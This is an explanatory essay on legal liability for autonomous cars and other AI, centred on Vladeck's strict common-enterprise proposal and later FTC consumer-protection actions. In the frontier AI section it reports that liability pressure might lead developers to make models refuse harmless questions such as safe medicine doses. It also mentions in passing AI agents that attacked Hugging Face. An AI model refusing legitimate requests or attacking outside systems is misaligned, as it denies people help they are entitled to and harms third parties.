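Vladeck's own solution is common enterprise liability, which the Federal Trade Commission uses against groups of related companies that commit fraud. Courts look at whether the companies are under common control, share offices and officers, mix their money and advertise together. If so, courts can treat them as one business and make any of them pay the whole judgment.

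Vladeck would need to change the doctrine in two ways. The companies would be liable even if they did not operate jointly, as long as they all worked toward building the car. They would also be liable even if none of them had done anything wrong, whereas the FTC has to prove a violation before it can make the whole group pay. Vladeck admits that this is a substantial departure. It arguably removes the doctrine's justification, which is that the boundaries between the companies were never real, because a carmaker and an independent sensor company have different owners and separate bank accounts. The FTC cases are therefore weak precedent for his rule, which has to rest on his four policy reasons.

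Common enterprise liability differs from "enterprise liability", which can apply to a whole industry. In *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), a federal court was willing to hold the makers of blasting caps collectively responsible for injuries to children. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court rejected that theory for a drug that many companies had sold, but let plaintiffs recover from manufacturers according to their market share. The plaintiffs in those cases couldn't identify the company that had made the product. Mrs. Arnold would know who made the car but not what went wrong with it, and Vladeck would not make rival carmakers pay her.

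Vladeck cites the federal vaccine injury program of 1986 as a similar system, in which rival manufacturers share the cost. A tax on vaccines pays for a fund that compensates injured children without proof of fault, and a family that finds the award inadequate can still go to court. But the history of vaccines also counts against Vladeck. Ramakrishnan thinks liability, including strict product liability, probably drove some useful vaccines off the market or reduced their production.

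In a hypothetical case, a court orders a carmaker, a software firm and a sensor maker to pay an injured pedestrian $3 million for an accident no one can explain, but the sensor maker is insolvent. If each company owed only an equal share, the pedestrian would collect $2 million. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $3 million from the carmaker, which must then try to recover part of it from the software firm.

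Courts often divide such a bill by fault, but here nobody was at fault. If the two solvent companies split it equally, each pays $1.5 million. If they instead split it in proportion to their shares of the car's price, say $45,000 for the carmaker and $4,000 for the software firm, the carmaker pays about $2.76 million and the software firm about $245,000. Vladeck gives no rule for choosing between these results. This is a serious omission, because he proposed joint liability so that suppliers would bear some of the cost.

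Many states have also abolished or limited joint and several liability. Florida is one of them, which is why Tesla owes only its one-third share of the compensation in the Key Largo case. A court in such a state might need the legislature's help to adopt the proposal.

### A car that carries its own insurance

Vladeck also suggests letting the victim sue the car. The law would treat the car as a legal person, as it does a corporation, and require it to carry insurance. The car would then be a principal, so nobody would have to ask whose agent it was. He likes that more people, including the owner, would help fund the insurance.

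But a car has no money, so its owner or manufacturer would have to pay the premium. A law requiring insurance for every driverless car could achieve the same thing without making the car a person. Personhood might also protect the makers at the victim's expense. If the car is the only defendant and its policy covers only $1 million, a pedestrian with a $3 million judgment can't collect the other $2 million, however rich the manufacturer is. Vladeck doesn't say whether the makers would remain liable alongside the car.

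Some supporters of personhood see this protection as an advantage. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) quotes Jacob Turner, who writes in *Robot Rules* that legal personality for AI could be "a valuable firewall" for existing legal persons. It also quotes a European Commission expert group that reached the opposite conclusion in 2019. The group found that people or existing legal persons are generally responsible for the risks, and that new laws directed at them would be better than creating a new kind of legal person.

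Some American states have rejected personhood for artificial intelligence. Idaho barred it in 2022, and Utah prohibited its government bodies from granting or recognizing it in 2024.

### Could courts infer fault instead?

In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019), Casey argues that courts don't need a new kind of strict liability, because victims can prove fault from the circumstances of an accident without finding a faulty line of code. The article's main example is a collision in San Francisco in December 2017. An automated car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, began to change lanes at 12 miles an hour, then moved back and clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had ridden into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson, but he sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. Casey expects such cars' detailed logs to help courts decide who was at fault.

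Casey also quotes the tort scholar William Prosser, who wrote that courts may infer negligence even when an accident is "more or less a mystery". Vladeck relies on the product liability version of this inference, which is narrower, so some of his inexplicable accidents might still reach a jury as negligence cases.

The gentle-braking case could well be one of them. The logs would show that the car detected Mrs. Arnold but did not brake hard, and a jury could find fault on that evidence alone.

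The European Union has legislated a similar inference. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. Victims still have to prove a defect, but courts must presume one if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or the defendant failed to disclose evidence the court required. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect is likely. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, which would help Mrs. Arnold if the manufacturer blamed something the car had learned on the road.

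The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It is less generous to victims than Vladeck's rule, because manufacturers can rebut these presumptions. They can also generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit that defense.

A 2014 paper from Brookings concludes that existing American law is enough, with a few narrow exceptions. One exception would protect a carmaker from liability for a self-driving system that another company installed after the sale. The paper argues that courts have adapted product liability to new technology for half a century and can keep doing so. It opposes broad new liability statutes and any attempt by Congress to override state law. Vladeck also wants judges to develop the law, which narrows their disagreement. But the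 paper's examples involve a defect, a careless company or a false promise, so they don't show how existing law would handle an accident that involves none of these.

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, would make it harder for victims to recover damages. Abbott thinks manufacturers are probably already strictly liable for harm done by autonomous machines. Once a manufacturer shows that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would hold the manufacturer liable only for negligence, judged by what the machine did rather than how the company designed it. Abbott (2020), in *Reasonable Robots*, adds that this test would be simpler. Under it, Mrs. Arnold, who lost her case against Reuther, might lose again.

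Abbott wants to encourage people to switch to safer machines, and some invented figures show why strict liability might discourage them. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people and are negligent in 60 of those cases, while driverless cars would injure only 70. If human drivers pay only for negligence and manufacturers pay for every injury, manufacturers pay 70 claims and human drivers pay 60, even though the driverless cars are safer. This is a good argument against strict liability for every accident, but a much weaker one against Vladeck's rule, which might make manufacturers pay for only one or two more of those 70 injuries.

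### Hospitals and frontier AI

*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* extends the proposal to medicine. It would hold the physician, the hospital and the manufacturer of a diagnostic system strictly liable as a common enterprise. At present, a patient has to sue each under different rules. The physician may have had no way to check the system's reasoning, the manufacturer may argue that it only had to warn the physician, and the hospital may not be liable for a physician it doesn't employ.

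The doctrine fits hospitals better than carmakers in one respect, because physicians and hospitals do work together on the same patient. But Vladeck designed his rule for machines that act without human direction, and he regards surgical robots as tools. A physician can usually reject a diagnostic system's advice. Strict liability could make careful physicians pay for following advice they had good reason to trust.

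Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict, product or vicarious liability for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. A developer receives only part of the benefit its model brings to society, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might make the model refuse useful questions, such as what dose of a common medicine is safe. Insurance is also harder to arrange for a model with thousands of uses than for a system that only drives a car.

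Very large disasters create another problem for strict liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so the threat of liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might find that the company took reasonable care by choosing the safer release, and the company could survive. This objection hardly affects Vladeck's rule when it is applied to car accidents, but it would matter if courts extended the rule to frontier AI.

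Ramakrishnan would still make negligence easier for victims to prove. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan accepts that strict liability limited to such malfunctions would avoid most of the objections, because the malfunctions are strong evidence of negligence. Vladeck's inexplicable accidents are different, since he assumes that it would be unreasonable to blame anyone for them.

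Negligence also covers harm from models that a company uses internally and hasn't sold, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Product liability may not cover such harm. But Ramakrishnan doesn't think any liability rule is sufficient for frontier AI, because the prospect of being sued can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. The article therefore calls for regulators or independent experts with the power to check that companies investigate and disclose these risks before anyone is hurt.

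## Vladeck's later views on algorithms and consumer protection

Two years after his liability essay, Vladeck returned to the subject of intelligent machines, this time focusing on consumer protection. He had spent nearly four years at the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate a company without waiting for a victim to sue.

*Consumer Protection in an Era of Big Data Analytics* (2016) begins with two futures from science fiction. In the hopeful one, machines do the dull work and help people solve problems they can't solve alone. Vladeck thinks this has largely come true, citing driverless cars, autopilots, surgical robots, factory robots and computers that trade stocks in microseconds without human input. In 2014 he had set autopilots and surgical robots aside as sophisticated tools. That distinction matters when a court has to trace an accident to somebody, but much less when asking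 what happens to people as machines take over decisions.

In the darker future, machines turn on humans. Vladeck notes that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk feared this might not be far off, but he says no machine of the time posed such a risk. He is more definite about jobs, blaming factory robots for "enormous economic dislocation" and for starting the erosion of the middle class. Economists disagree about how much of that damage came from robots and how much from trade.

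A worker who loses her job to a robot would receive no compensation under Vladeck's 2014 proposal, because the robot did what its makers intended and there was no accident to explain.

### Decisions that go unnoticed

Big data analytics means combining large collections of records, such as purchases, web browsing and locations, to predict how people will behave. Companies use the predictions to decide who gets a loan, a job or a discount. A wrong prediction can cost a person money, and she may never find out about it.

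Suppose a lender's software wrongly marks a woman as a risky borrower because of something in her browsing history, and she pays 9% interest instead of 7% on a five-year loan of $20,000. The mistake costs her about $1,150. Federal law may entitle her to a notice that she can check her credit report, but checking it won't help, because the report is correct. Unlike Mrs. Arnold, who knew that a car had hit her, the borrower doesn't know that anything went wrong. Even if she did, she would be unlikely to hire an engineer to recover $1,150.

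Vladeck's rule for inexplicable accidents couldn't easily help her even if she found out, because it builds on product liability, which generally covers injury and property damage but not purely financial losses. She might have a claim under credit or discrimination law, depending on why the software marked her down.

A regulator can more easily find this kind of mistake, since it can demand a company's records and compare thousands of decisions. But it may not be able to compensate her. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual way of getting money back for consumers. The FTC can still seek refunds, but through a slower process that covers fewer cases. It is therefore better at stopping a practice than at getting victims compensated, which was the subject of Vladeck's original question.

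### Privacy policies and the Sears case

Vladeck doubted that companies could resolve worries about personal data by publishing a privacy policy and asking customers to agree to it, as they had long done. In a 2009 interview with the New York Times, soon after he took over the Bureau of Consumer Protection, he said he didn't believe most consumers read the policies or understood them if they did. He thought lawyers wrote them mainly to protect their clients, and admitted that he had trouble understanding them himself.

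The FTC's case against Sears, which it settled in June 2009, shows what worried him. Sears had offered customers $10 to join an online community and install software that would track their "online browsing". According to the FTC, the software also recorded the contents of their shopping carts on other companies' websites, along with bank statements and prescription records from supposedly secure pages. Sears disclosed the full extent of the tracking only in a long license agreement. The settlement required Sears to destroy the data. If it ever offered such software again, it had to explain the tracking prominently, outside the license agreement, before anyone installed it.

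Vladeck defended the case even though nobody had shown that the customers lost money. He argued that people's dignity is at stake when a stranger looks through their financial records without a legitimate reason. This idea of harm is wider than the one in his 2014 essay, which is about physical injuries that a court can value in dollars.

Sears could reply that it had disclosed everything and compensated the customers. No court ruled on that argument, because the company settled. The FTC's legal theory was also narrower than Vladeck's defense of it. The agency charged Sears with deception, which requires a misleading statement or omission that matters to consumers but doesn't require proof that anyone suffered a loss. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits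 don't outweigh it. An affront to dignity is much harder to fit into that test.

The distinction matters for the borrower too. The FTC could charge the lender with deception if it had promised not to use browsing history. Without such a promise or any other misleading conduct, the agency would probably have to prove that the practice was unfair.

### After the FTC

Vladeck continued this work when he returned to teaching. Georgetown Law credits him and Alvaro Bedoya with founding its Center on Privacy & Technology, and says his more recent writing deals with privacy and with technology that harms consumers. In October 2024 he was a guest on a Brookings podcast about children's safety on social media. Turner Lee, Vladeck and Engle (2024), in *Can social media platforms engage in their own self-regulation?*, addressed a question related to his former job at the FTC, which often enforces the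 promises companies make about their own conduct.

Vladeck's 2014 proposal is still discussed in its original form. In a 2025 commentary on self-driving cars, Brookings takes his position from that essay and suggests that his strict liability amounts to a "reasonable computer driver" standard, under which a manufacturer pays when its car drives worse than other driverless cars would. That describes his treatment of Mrs. Arnold's easier case quite well, but not his rule for inexplicable accidents, which requires no such comparison.

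Brookings would also apply its preferred human-driver standard to inexplicable accidents. That would cover many of the accidents that worry Vladeck, such as a car driving into wet cement for no apparent reason, but not an accident in which the car hits a pedestrian whom a good human driver would also have hit.

### The FTC since 2025

The FTC has recently become more reluctant to treat an AI tool as unlawful because of what its users might do with it. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, over a feature that could produce detailed product reviews from very little input. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025), the resulting order barred Rytr from offering AI services that probably helped users write false or misleading reviews.

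The FTC set aside its order against Rytr on December 22, 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* (2025), it did so because it now believed that the facts in its complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation without helping consumers. The second reason came from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had directed the agency to review its existing orders. The reversal was the first under the plan. Andrew Ferguson, the agency's chairman by then, had voted against the case in 2024.

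The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the FTC to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI practice unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, 2025). This requirement would make a case like the borrower's harder to start, because the evidence is in the lender's records and the people affected don't know to complain. It would have less effect on a case like Sears, which rested on deception.

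The FTC's next step on AI also concerns deception. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) dates the proposed statement to July 1, 2026, and contrasts it with the agency's earlier AI work, which was mostly about exaggerated claims of what a product could do. The FTC (2026) now proposes that a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its AI system's answers to serve an undisclosed ideological aim. It reasons that companies lead people to expect accurate and objective answers, sometimes without saying so outright. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal and gave the public until July 31 to comment.

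The Sears settlement suggests that a company could not comply just by mentioning its aims somewhere in its terms of service, since the FTC objected in that case to a disclosure that was complete but hard to find.

The proposal also bears on decisions like the lender's. The FTC singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it says appears to force companies to alter their models' output to suit the state's ideology. It argues that federal law overrides such a statute where the two conflict. As passed in 2024, the act required companies that use AI for important decisions, including lending and hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They also had to tell people the reasons for a decision against them and give them a chance to correct wrong data.

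Those last duties would help people discover mistakes, and a company can carry them out without changing its model's output. Even if a court accepted the FTC's argument about altered output, it could leave those duties in place. The court would also judge that argument for itself, because a policy statement explains how the agency reads the law and doesn't bind judges.
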